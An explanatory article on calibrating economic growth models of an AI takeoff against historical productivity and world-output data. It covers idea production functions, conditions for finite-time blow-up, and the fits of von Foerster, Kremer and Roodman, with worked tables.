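# Calibrating growth models of AI takeoff against historical productivity data

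## What does it mean to calibrate an AI takeoff on past growth?

An AI takeoff is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do most of the research that improves technology, including AI itself, and progress speeds up as a result. Forecasters who try to quantify a takeoff usually borrow a model from the economics of long-run growth. They calibrate it by choosing parameters that make it reproduce past progress, such as the rise in American productivity since 1950. Then they change the assumption about who does the research and run the same equations forward. This method relies on the strong assumption that parameters estimated from human researchers still hold after machines take over the work.

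### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the increase in a quantity over a period, as a share of its level. If the rate stays constant, growth is exponential and the quantity doubles at regular intervals. The doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the annual percentage growth rate. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, the economist Charles Jones (2021) reports that GDP per person in the United States has grown by around 2% a year for the past 150 years, which means it has doubled about every 35 years. AI software has improved much faster. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By that measure, software efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed for a given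 level of performance, doubled about every nine months.

Growth is faster than exponential when the growth rate itself keeps rising. If an economy starts out growing at 2% a year and its growth rate rises in proportion to its size, the first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5, and the third a little over six. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 50 years, but the model clearly stops applying before then. At a constant 2%, the economy would have a doubling time of 35 years, but this one doubles in 25 because its growth rate rises along the way. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) show the same discrepancy for AI software in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. A doubling time of 4.5 months corresponds to growth of 0.154 a month, but in their accelerating example the first doubling takes only 3.94 months.

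### Productivity as a stand-in for technology

Economists measure technology indirectly, usually through total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured labour and capital do not account for. In Jones's breakdown of American growth since the 1950s, for example, output per person grew by about 2% a year. Longer schooling contributed 0.5 percentage points of that, and a rise in the share of people with jobs contributed 0.2. Capital grew in line with output, so it contributed nothing on this way of counting. The remaining 1.3 points are TFP growth.

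A residual of this kind also includes gains that did not come from new ideas. Jones attributes roughly 0.3 of the 1.3 points to a better allocation of talent as discrimination against women and Black Americans declined, which leaves 1.0 for new ideas. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, but if it is about right, a forecaster who equates TFP with technology overstates the growth of ideas by 30% and credits researchers with gains they did not produce. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point to the same bias in *Estimating Idea Production*, and add that TFP estimates also depend on how schooling, wages and real GDP are treated.

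### The idea production function

The equation at the centre of most calibrated takeoff models describes how research turns into technology:

dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · E^λ

Economists call it the idea production function. A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the new technology produced per year. E is research effort, which might be the number of researchers, or research spending divided by a researcher's wage. θ is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research.

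The exponent λ measures the returns to research effort. When effort rises by 1% at a given moment, the flow of new ideas rises by λ%. Doubling the number of researchers doubles that flow if λ = 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ = 0.5, because some researchers duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes".

β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Its role is clearer after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of technology as θ · E^λ / A^β. If β is 1, then an economy whose technology has doubled gets half the growth rate from the same researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives examples from AI itself. Developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data, and nobody can make those discoveries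 a second time. Jones sometimes writes the exponent on A as φ, with φ = 1 − β. When φ is positive, past discoveries still raise the absolute flow of new ones. When it is negative, that is when β exceeds 1, they lower it.

On a steady growth path, technology and research effort each grow at a constant rate. This requires E^λ and A^β to grow at the same rate, so technology's growth rate equals λ/β times that of effort. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, written r. If r were one half, for example, effort growing by 4% a year would sustain technology growth of 2% a year. The ratio is also the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Notation varies, though, and Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses r for the total exponent on A after AI has taken over the research.

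### Exogenous, endogenous and semi-endogenous growth

In an exogenous growth model, technology improves at a rate set outside the model. Erdil and colleagues point out that the idea production function includes this case, because setting λ and β to zero makes technology grow at the rate θ regardless of research effort. Such a model can describe a century of steady growth well enough, but it can't be used to study a takeoff because replacing researchers with machines has no effect in it.

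In endogenous growth models, growth results from decisions inside the model, above all the decision to do research. In the first generation, which began with Paul Romer's work in 1990, β is zero and λ is one. A constant number of researchers then sustains constant exponential growth, and doubling their number permanently doubles the growth rate. This fits American history badly, because research effort has risen enormously since the 1930s while TFP growth, as Jones notes, has stayed level or declined. Groth (2016), in *Robustness issues and scale effects*, calls these models "fully endogenous" and stresses that they rest on a knife-edge assumption, because with constant research effort, growth peters out if β is slightly above zero, and output becomes infinite at a finite date if β is slightly below it.

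Semi-endogenous models, which Jones introduced in 1995, have β above zero. Growth still comes from research, but ideas get harder to find, so steady growth needs a steadily growing research effort. With human researchers, that ultimately means a growing population. Jones attributes only about 0.3 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in American incomes to population growth. He attributes the rest to more schooling, a larger share of people in research and better allocation of talent, none of which can rise forever. Once these level off, his model gives long-run growth of 0.3% a year if population keeps growing at 1% a year.

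### What changes in a takeoff

The same semi-endogenous equation lies behind most forecasts of an AI takeoff. Only the source of E differs. In Jones's simple model, population grows at its own pace and does not respond to technology. AI labour does respond. In Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* the research institute sets E = cA, where c is the stock of compute and A the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Substituting this into the idea production function gives

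dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

With compute fixed, the growth rate of technology is now proportional to A^ε, where the feedback exponent ε is λ − β. Better technology supplies more research effort (λ) but also leaves harder problems to solve (β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next, and progress accelerates with no growth in human labour, compute or any other outside input. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration. They prefer this term to "recursive self-improvement", which some writers apply to any feedback from AI to AI research and others only to full automation.

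Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue cautiously in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that progress might accelerate once AI systems can design and build more capable ones. E = cA is a much stronger claim, because it treats research effort as a single quantity, in which enough weak researchers add up to a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Ord argues that a model in which A is efficiency may instead understate what could happen, because it describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour but leaves out any gain in its intelligence.

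A model in which partial automation raises growth also has to explain why past automation of research has not visibly done so. Computers, lasers, laboratory equipment and the internet have been taking over parts of research for a century, so the historical record already includes a good deal of automation, yet American growth has not risen. Jones concedes that growth might have fallen without these technologies, so the record does not refute the model. One possible explanation is the "weak links" described in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), which are tasks that machines cannot yet do and that hold back total output when everything else gets cheap.

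### A calibration in miniature

Suppose technology in some field grew steadily by 20% a year while human research effort grew steadily by 10%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives r = 2. These rates don't determine λ and β individually, because any pair with that ratio fits them equally well. Now suppose AI replaces the human researchers, at first supplying the same amount of effort, and compute stays fixed from then on.

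| | λ | β | ε | Growth rate at the switch | Growth rate once technology is ten times higher | Years to get there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% | 63% | 6.8 |
| Fit B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20% | 32% | 9.2 |

Growth accelerates under both fits, but at different paces. The gap widens if AI supplies more effort than the humans did. With ten times as much on the first day, the growth rate jumps to 200% under fit A and to about 50% under fit B. Tadepalli finds the same limit in a richer model, where the data determine some ratios of parameters but not each parameter separately.

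To separate λ from β, a forecaster needs to see how technology responded after research effort changed pace, which can take a long time. Jones calculates that an economy growing at 2% would take 14 years to move halfway to a steady rate of 1% if β = 3, and 203 years if β = 0.2. So if ideas get harder to find only slowly, several decades of data may all belong to one long transition. Dividing growth rates is then unreliable even for estimating r, because the formula holds only on the steady path.

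Using the record of human research to predict AI research requires a further assumption, which Cunningham and colleagues state explicitly. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into one measure of effort, and assume that all of it acts on existing technology in the same way. In a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of them describe their calibration as "very loose" and a first draft.

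### What forecasters calibrate on

The longest record covers world output and population. Ord summarises Michael Kremer's 1993 finding that growth over the last million years sped up roughly in proportion to the number of people alive. For most of that time, technology fed back into its own production, because better techniques supported more people, who had more ideas. World output is therefore the only record of a whole economy with this feedback loop closed, and we can use it to check whether such a loop ever produced acceleration over a long period. But the loop depended on births and harvests, so we can infer little from its pace about software.

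A forecaster can use national statistics on research and productivity to measure E and A separately and so estimate r. But it is hard to match productivity to the research that produced it. Jones points out that Luxembourg doesn't rely only on the ideas of its own researchers, so part of the research effort behind a country's productivity is foreign. Matching can be impossible even for a single technology. Erdil and colleagues quote Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, who wanted to include the falling price of light in their study of research productivity. They gave up because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to the fall, and they could not construct a data series for the research behind them.

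Data on AI software come closest to the process that a takeoff would speed up, but they cover only a few years. The A in E = cA is the efficiency of running AI systems, whereas many of the available series measure the efficiency of training them, which Epoch AI regards as an inexact match. Hardware also improved at a similar rate over the same years. If better chips made the software discoveries possible, a fit to researcher numbers alone overstates the researchers' contribution.

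### Threshold, speed and ceiling

Whether progress would accelerate, how fast it would go and where it would stop are separate questions, and fitting a model to past data can answer one without answering the others. In the simple model with fixed compute, whether progress accelerates depends only on whether r exceeds 1. The first question is the easiest to test against historical data because r is a ratio.

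Calculating the speed of a takeoff requires separate values for λ and β, along with the growth rate and the amount of AI labour available at the moment of the switch. The result is also sensitive to how the starting doubling time is defined. Li and colleagues start their accelerating example from a doubling time of 4.5 months. The model reaches infinity after 16.65 months if that figure describes the current growth rate, and after 19 months if it describes the first actual doubling. They offer such dates as illustrations, not forecasts.

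The idea production function has no ceiling. A modeller can add one, as Jones does when he considers a best possible idea. Fully automated research would reach it in finite time, and growth would then come from accumulating machines. Past growth gives little guidance on where to put such a limit because, as Ord points out, the early part of an S-shaped curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. Knowledge of the particular technology can give more guidance. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level computing routines that run at 50% efficiency, where further work can at most double their speed, whatever the value of r.

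## When does a growth model reach infinity in finite time?

A growth model reaches infinity in finite time when its doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a limited period. Mathematicians call this a finite-time blow-up, or a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it to happen literally, and most modellers interpret the date as the point by which their equations must have stopped applying. In the simple model of automated research, the sign of the feedback exponent ε = λ − β determines whether such a date exists.

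### The blow-up date

When AI systems do all the research and the stock of compute stays fixed, the idea production function takes the form derived earlier:

dA/dt = c · A^(1+ε)

where c now collects all the constants, including the stock of compute. Write A0 for the level of technology at the start and g0 = c · A0^ε for the growth rate at the start. To solve the equation, move every A to one side, which gives A^(−1−ε) dA = c dt, and integrate from the start to time t:

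(A0^(−ε) − A^(−ε)) / ε = c · t

Rearranging for A gives

A(t) = A0 · (1 − ε · g0 · t)^(−1/ε)

If ε is positive, the bracket shrinks to zero at the date

T* = 1 / (ε · g0)

and A goes to infinity there. The growth rate at time t is g0 / (1 − ε · g0 · t), so it has only doubled when half the time to T* has passed, and has risen tenfold when nine tenths have passed. Each doubling of technology takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before. With ε = 0.39 that factor is 0.76, and the ever shorter doublings add up to a finite total.

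If ε is zero, the growth rate doesn't depend on A and growth is exponential. If ε is negative, the bracket grows instead of shrinking. Technology still rises without limit, but only as a power of time, and its growth rate falls towards zero.

The table uses Li and colleagues' starting growth rate, g0 = 0.154 per month. Their ε of 0.39 is λ − β, where λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 are the central estimates for AI research in a working paper by Chan and co-authors.

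| ε | Technology after 12 months (start = 1) | After 16 months | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 26 | about 4,100 | 16.65 months |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 17 | about 65 months |
| 0 | 6.3 | 12 | never |
| −0.1 | 5.5 | 9.1 | never |

After a year, the paths for ε = 0.1 and ε = −0.1 differ by only about 40%, although the first reaches infinity in finite time and growth on the second slows forever. T* is also very sensitive to ε when ε is small, because ε is in the denominator. Halving ε from 0.1 to 0.05 increases T* by more than five years.

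Li and colleagues show that if a forecaster is unsure about ε and assigns positive probability density to values just above zero, the average waiting time is infinite, even after excluding every case without a blow-up. The cases with tiny ε have such long waits that no finite average exists. The median is still usable. For a range of r that runs from 0.727 to 2.094 with 90% probability, they calculate a median wait of 17.3 months given that r exceeds 1, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7.4% chance of more than ten. These figures are only as reliable as the assumed range for r.

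The smooth equation also treats progress as continuous, but real improvements arrive one at a time. Li and colleagues prove that the threshold stays at r = 1 when improvements arrive at random, so chance affects when a blow-up happens but not whether it does. Even with every parameter known exactly, the date varies, and larger improvements make it vary more. If each improvement raises A by 1%, nine runs in ten blow up between 15.5 and 17.9 months. If each one doubles A, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months.

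### Why human researchers don't produce a blow-up

With human researchers, E does not depend on A, and the same equation behaves quite differently. It helps to look at A^β instead of A. For β above zero, the idea production function is equivalent to

d(A^β)/dt = β · θ · E^λ

The right-hand side no longer contains the level of technology, so A^β at any date is its starting value plus a constant times the accumulated flow of E^λ. It can be infinite only if that accumulated flow is infinite, and a finite population can't do an infinite amount of research in a finite time.

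This is why the model in Jones's (1995) *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* does not reach infinity in finite time by itself. If the number of researchers is constant, A^β rises linearly and the growth rate of technology falls towards zero. If the number of researchers grows at a constant rate, technology approaches the steady growth path.

If the human workforce is constant, there is no feedback through λ, so the exponent in the three cases above is just −β. This exponent is negative in Jones's model and zero in Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), so growth in Romer's model is exponential.

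The two models also differ on the effect of workforce size. In *Growth* (1998), Jones explains that population size generally affects either the long-run growth rate or the long-run level of income in models where ideas drive growth. It affects the growth rate in Romer's model. In the semi-endogenous model, doubling the number of researchers eventually raises technology to 2^r times the level it would otherwise have had, and growth then returns to its old rate. With r = 0.5, the gain is 41%.

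Automating research therefore replaces −β with λ − β. A forecaster who takes both values from the human record assumes that β has the same causes after automation. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) treats AI as the latest stage of an automation that began more than 200 years ago, but suggests that research may get harder partly because people need ever longer to learn what their predecessors knew. An AI system that can absorb far more knowledge might escape this burden, though Aghion and colleagues note that it would not escape a shortage of good ideas. To the extent that the burden of learning raised β in the past, the historical value understates ε for AI research.

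### When machines also build the machines

The models so far have had fixed compute. An economy that makes computers and robots can multiply its machines, which changes the condition for reaching infinity in finite time. Aghion and colleagues distinguish a "Type I" explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date.

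If machines do all the work of producing goods, output is Y = AK, where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of capital. When the economy invests a share s of its output and nothing wears out, dK/dt = sAK, so capital grows at the rate sA. If people still do the research and A improves by a constant percentage a year, the growth rate of capital rises exponentially, which is a Type I explosion.

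Suppose machines do the research while people still make the goods. Output is A times a fixed number of workers, and research effort is proportional to K. Aghion and colleagues study this case with λ = 1 and find a Type II explosion if 1 − β is positive. With a general λ, the condition is λ > β, as in the model with fixed compute. The historical estimate of r would still determine whether the model predicts an explosion.

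They mention the combination of the two cases but do not solve it. With machines making all the goods and doing all the research, the equations are

dK/dt = s · A · K

dA/dt = θ · K^λ · A^(1−β)

where θ also absorbs the research effort that one unit of capital supplies. Try a solution in which A = a / (T* − t) and K = b · (T* − t)^(−p), with a, b and p still to find. Capital then grows at the rate p / (T* − t). According to the first equation this must equal sA, which is s · a / (T* − t), so a = p/s. In the second equation, the left-hand side is proportional to (T* − t)^(−2) and the right-hand side to (T* − t)^(−pλ−1+β). The two exponents match if

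p = (1 + β) / λ

and the constant b can then be chosen to make the two sides equal. Since p is positive for every positive λ and β, the solution always exists. Technology is proportional to 1/(T* − t), capital is proportional to (T* − t)^(−(1+β)/λ), and both become infinite at T*.

Other starting points lead to the same behaviour. Dividing the second equation by the first removes time from the problem:

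dA/dK = (θ/s) · K^(λ−1) · A^(−β)

Integrating this shows that A^(1+β) ends up proportional to K^λ, whatever the economy's starting point. Capital then follows an equation of the same form as the software model's, with dK/dt proportional to K^(1 + λ/(1+β)), where λ/(1+β) replaces λ − β. A larger β makes this term smaller but cannot make it negative.

With fixed compute, better software is the only source of extra research effort, so acceleration requires software to improve faster than the remaining problems get harder. In the machine economy, research effort grows even without new discoveries, because machines build more machines. Any improvement in A, however slow, makes them build faster.

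β still affects the date. Suppose λ = 1 and the economy is already on the solution above, with capital growing by 3% a year. The blow-up comes after 67 years if β = 1 and after 133 years if β = 3. With fixed compute, β = 3 would give ε = −2 and a rapid slowdown.

Full automation is not always necessary for this result. Aghion and colleagues consider an economy in which machines do a share x of the tasks in production and a share z of the tasks in research. They assume a Cobb-Douglas technology, in which more of one input can always make up for less of another. In the notation used here, with output proportional to A, their condition for a Type II explosion becomes

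z · λ > (1 − x) · β

At x = 0 and z = 1, this condition is the familiar λ > β. As x approaches 1, the right-hand side goes to zero and β stops mattering. With λ = 1 and β = 3, machines would have to do more than three quarters of the tasks in both activities to meet the condition. The last step of the published proof is wrong. Jones notes this in the margin of his own copy and thanks the economist Phil Trammell for finding the error and supplying a correct proof.

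Whether output reaches infinity in finite time depends heavily on the assumed elasticity of substitution between tasks, and also on depreciation. If the elasticity is below 1, any essential task that only people can do holds back output, and Aghion and colleagues find no explosion until machines can do all the essential tasks. If capital wears out at a rate δ that exceeds sA, the stock of machines shrinks at first, and research may stop before technology has improved enough to reverse the decline.

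*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) reaches a similar result with data in place of research. Every task performed produces data that makes machines better at that task, which widens the range of tasks machines can do more cheaply than people. If capital can accumulate, output becomes infinite in finite time, even if returns to data diminish steeply and tasks are poor substitutes for each other. If the capital stock is fixed, automation is slow in the long run, and the share of tasks left to people declines only as a power of time. The result depends on the assumption that people and machines are perfect substitutes within each task, so it can't establish whether machines will be able to do every task at an affordable cost.

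If a historical estimate of r below 1 carried over to AI, it would rule out self-sustaining acceleration through software alone, but not an explosion in an economy where machines make all the goods and do all the research. Past growth rates provide little evidence about whether future technology could make such an economy possible.

### What removes the infinity

Each of these blow-ups depends on a power law that holds at every level of technology. Ord replaces the power law with a general relationship dA/dt = f(A). The time needed to gain a small amount dA is dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from A0 to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) over that range. If f is always positive, there is a blow-up exactly when this integral is finite.

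A power above 1 makes the integral finite. But if f(A) = A · log A, the integral is infinite, and technology grows as the exponential of an exponential. Ord thinks this form is plausible if A measures the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, for example because they learn a little from each other. The growth rate then keeps rising but never reaches infinity. Because the integral extends over all levels of technology, measurements over a finite range cannot show whether it converges. A forecaster who infers a singularity from past acceleration therefore relies on an assumption about the shape of f beyond the data.

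Physical limits change f at high levels of A. If f falls to zero at some ceiling, technology levels off there. Li and colleagues show that there is also no blow-up under a weaker limit, where the growth rate merely stops rising. Aghion and colleagues point to limits on particular inputs. The speed of the fastest computers has risen by a factor of about 10^11 since the Second World War, whereas power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics limits how efficient they can get. If electricity is essential to production and hard to replace, slow progress in generating it holds back output however fast computing improves.

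They also describe a limit that comes from incentives. Suppose every innovation has one step that machines can do and another that needs people, and each new product displaces the one before. As innovations arrive faster, a firm can expect to lose its advantage almost immediately, so the private return on the human step falls to zero and innovation tapers off.

A delay between discovery and use also prevents a blow-up, even if technology has no ceiling at all. In their preprint of October 2026, Li and colleagues assume that an improvement reaches the AI workforce only after a time D, for instance because developers first have to train a new model, while the difficulty of the next idea depends on what has already been discovered. Research effort at time t then depends on A(t − D). Using A^β again, which they call B, the equation becomes

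dB/dt = C · B(t − D)^r

where C is a constant. During the first interval of length D, the right-hand side contains only levels of technology from before the start. These are finite, so B is finite at the end of the interval. During the next interval the right-hand side contains only levels from the first, so B is finite again, and so on. No value of r, however large, produces an infinity at a finite date. The argument also covers the machine economy if new technology takes a fixed time to reach the factories, because the growth rate of capital then depends on a level of A that is already known.

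Growth is still extremely fast if r exceeds 1. In the long run, each delay period multiplies the logarithm of A by about r. With r = 1.386 and a delay of three months, log A doubles about every 6.4 months, so technology that has improved a millionfold would reach a trillionfold improvement about 6.4 months later.

Growth takes a while to reach that pace. With g0 = 0.154 a month and technology constant during the three months before the start, solving the equation numerically gives only a tenfold improvement by month 16.65, when the version without a delay reaches infinity. A thousandfold improvement takes almost 33 months. Growth slows at first because the problems get harder immediately, while the better researchers arrive three months later. Li and colleagues add that their theorem depends on where the delay enters and does not cover a system with a second feedback channel that works instantly.

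Few delays stay fixed when research speeds up, though, and Ord asks what happens when they shrink. He calls the time for one round of improvement the generation time. In a 1985 example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers and therefore work twice as fast on the next doubling. If the first round takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many rounds fit into four years. Ord proves that a process with discrete rounds reaches infinity at a finite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite and there is no singularity, however large the gain from each round. If the rounds shorten slightly faster, in proportion to 1/n^1.01, even small and diminishing gains can produce a singularity.

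The generation time is easy to confuse with the doubling time that forecasters usually report. If every round takes three months but brings a larger multiple than the last, the doubling time shrinks towards zero, but the generation time stays at three months and there is no singularity.

Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and improving the main training run of a model takes months. Changing the software around a finished model can take seconds, but he expects the gains from that alone to run out quickly. If generation times have a minimum above zero and each generation improves A by a constant percentage, growth accelerates while automation shortens the generations, then settles into a much faster exponential. Eventually A levels off at whatever ceiling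 applies.

Such a path could look hyperbolic for years, so a model with a singularity might fit it well until the rounds stopped getting shorter. The idea production function doesn't include the generation time, so a forecaster can't recover the lower limit on generation time by fitting λ and β to past output. The laboratories would have to provide that information. Ord suggests requiring them to report how long a round currently takes, especially for the main training run and for the reinforcement learning that follows it.

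## Does the long history of world output follow such a curve?

On average, the world economy has grown faster the larger it has become. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) estimates that gross world product (GWP), the world's total annual output, doubled between 2000 and 2019. Its earliest doublings may have taken thousands of years. A curve that reaches infinity in finite time reproduces this acceleration with very few parameters. But it fits the last few decades badly, and much of the evidence for earlier periods comes from rough guesses of population.

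### A doomsday in November 2026

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster, with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population estimates. They started from an equation in which the growth rate depends on the size of the population, N:

dN/dt = s · N^(1+B)

Here s is a constant. The exponent B has the same effect on population as ε had on technology, so any value above zero leads to a singularity. They reasoned that two groups that each grow at 1% a year together also grow at 1%, so exponential growth requires no interaction between them. If people copy each other's inventions, a larger population has more inventions to copy and can grow faster.

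Their estimate of B was close to 1, which makes population inversely proportional to the time left before the singularity. They dated the singularity to Friday 13 November 2026. The exact day was mostly a joke, according to Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019), but the year came from the fit, give or take a few years.

When B is 1, population multiplied by the number of years left is constant, so one population figure determines the rest of the curve. The table compares the curve that passes through 3.04 billion people in 1960 with Roodman's population series.

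| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 12 | 6.9 |
| 2019 | 26 | 7.6 |

Population kept up with the curve for more than twenty years after the paper came out, then fell behind it in the 1980s. The growth rate had already peaked, at 2.1% a year in 1968, and has since halved, as Roodman (2020) points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. If population grew 1% a year from the 2019 figure, it would be a little over 8 billion in November 2026, when the curve goes to infinity.

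### More people, more ideas, more people

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave the curve an economic explanation. In the simplest version of his model, output is Y = A · N^α, where A is technology, N is population, and α is below 1 because people share a fixed amount of land. When output rises, population grows until income per person falls back to subsistence, as Thomas Malthus had argued. Kremer also assumed that everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea and that everyone can use it, so technology grows at a rate π · N.

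If Y/N stays at the subsistence level, N^(1−α) is proportional to A. Population then grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology:

(dN/dt)/N = π · N / (1−α)

This is von Foerster's equation with B = 1.

Kremer tested this using population estimates that go back a million years. He calculated the average annual growth rate between each pair of neighbouring dates, then examined how it varied with the population at the earlier date. Roodman reports that Kremer's estimate of B, using data up to 1960, is 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. Another of Kremer's regressions gives 1.03. Roodman's own method gives only 0.56 for population since 10,000 BCE.

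A value below 1 is what we would expect if ideas get harder to find. Putting the general idea production function into Kremer's model, with N as research effort, gives

B = λ − (1−α) · β

So a fit to population constrains only a combination of λ, β and α. For example, if λ is 1, B = 0.56 implies a β of about 1.3 when α is 2/3 and about 0.9 when α is 1/2.

Kremer also looked for evidence outside this time series. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and people in different regions could no longer share ideas. When Europeans restored contact around 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is the order we would expect if larger populations invent more.

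The comparison supports the claim that population size matters for technology, but it involves only a few regions, which also differed in climate, crops and animals. We also can't estimate the size of B from the order of the regions alone. Growth rates from each region before 1500 would be a stronger test. Roodman considered this test but gave up on it, because Eurasia dominates the world total throughout and the series for the Americas is too short and uncertain.

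### World output as a random path

Roodman prefers output to population because he regards it as a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. His series starts in 10,000 BCE with output of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars (4 million people at $400 a year each). It reaches $78 billion in 1 CE, $274 billion in 1500, $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019.

His equation adds depreciation and chance to von Foerster's:

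dY = (s · Y^(1+B) + δ · Y) dt + σ · Y^(1+B/2) dW

Y is now GWP. The first term is growth that feeds on itself, and the second is decay at a constant rate, since δ turns out to be slightly negative. dW represents random shocks that arrive at every moment, and σ sets their size. A shock changes the level of output and therefore all later growth, as inventing the wheel a thousand years earlier would have. Kremer's regression leaves out this lasting effect because it attaches an independent error to each observed growth rate. When Roodman tried both methods on artificial data with a known B, the estimates of B from Kremer's method scattered almost three times as widely.

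To estimate the equation, Roodman substitutes X = Y^(−B), which falls as output rises and hits zero when output becomes infinite. Economists already use the equation for X to model interest rates, and the exact probability distribution of X at any later date is known, given its value today. Roodman can therefore calculate how likely each observation is, given the one before it, and choose the parameters that make the whole series most likely. He gives the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones.

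His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from output in 2019, half of the simulated paths reach infinity by 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side. The probability that a path never does so is about 10^(−69), though only if the equation is exactly right. The date depends on which data go into the fit:

| Data | B | Median explosion |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, one observation per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
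| From 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 1 million BCE, one observation per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, stopped in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| An older series by Brad De Long, stopped in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

On the preferred series, a forecaster in 2000 would have expected to wait 31 years for the explosion, and a forecaster in 2019 would still have expected to wait 28. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds a similar instability further back. Growth between the years 0 and 500 implies an explosion between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 implies one around 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 implies one in the late 20th century.

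### How well the equation predicts

Roodman simulated 10,000 histories starting in 10,000 BCE, and actual output stays mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the simulated histories differ enormously and Roodman chose the parameters to fit the one history we have. In a smaller set of twenty simulations, output explodes by 3000 BCE in one and has not exploded by 5000 CE in others.

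A harder test is to fit the equation only to the data before a given date and then predict the next observation. If the equation were right, the outcomes would be spread evenly over the predicted percentiles, in no particular order. Instead, output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. The last four observations, from 1990 to 2019, are all at low percentiles. A test on the fit to all the data rejects the hypothesis that successive errors are independent (p = 0.007).

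We can measure the fitted equation's recent error by putting in actual output and comparing the predicted growth rate with the rate that followed.

| Period | Fitted growth rate at the start | Actual average growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1960–1970 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 2000–2010 | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.6% |

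By 2019 the fitted growth rate is about 7% a year, roughly double the actual rate of 3.6%. The 2047 date is calculated from the fitted rate. If we keep B at 0.55 but start from the actual rate, the blow-up formula gives a date around 2070.

The equation also overstates how erratic modern growth is. Its random term must grow with the economy for the substitution that makes the mathematics tractable to work. With the fitted parameters, a typical shock changes annual growth by half a percentage point in 10,000 BCE and by ten percentage points in 2019. But annual growth in Roodman's series ranged only from −0.7% to 7.3% between 1950 and 2019. Because the equation includes so much noise, even a long shortfall appears only mildly unlikely. Roodman acknowledges that this constraint may distort his estimate of the randomness in economic history.

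The equation does worse on other data. When Roodman fits it to output per person, the median simulated history explodes before 6600 BCE, because a single variable can't produce thousands of years of near-constant incomes followed by a sudden rise. When he starts the GWP series in 1 million BCE instead of 10,000 BCE and uses annual data after 1950, the equation implies a 98% chance that humanity would never take off. One explanation he offers is that humanity succeeded against the odds, and only those who succeed are around to notice. The other, which he thinks is certainly true, is that the model leaves too much out.

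Roodman does not expect output to become infinite, and he simulates an economy in which the same feedback ends in collapse. Its five inputs are technology, capital, population, education and natural resources. If the stock of resources is fixed, output still explodes. He then lets the stock regenerate by 0.1% a year and makes production use it up. At first the resources accumulate, which brings the explosion forward by about a thousand years. As output shoots up, it exhausts the resources and falls to zero. The parameters are illustrative, and nobody in this economy responds to scarcity by using less or finding substitutes, so we can't use the simulation to estimate how likely a collapse is.

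### A few jumps instead of a smooth curve

The high readings of the 19th century and the low ones since 1990 suggest that growth changed in steps. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) describes the history of world output as three periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the one before.

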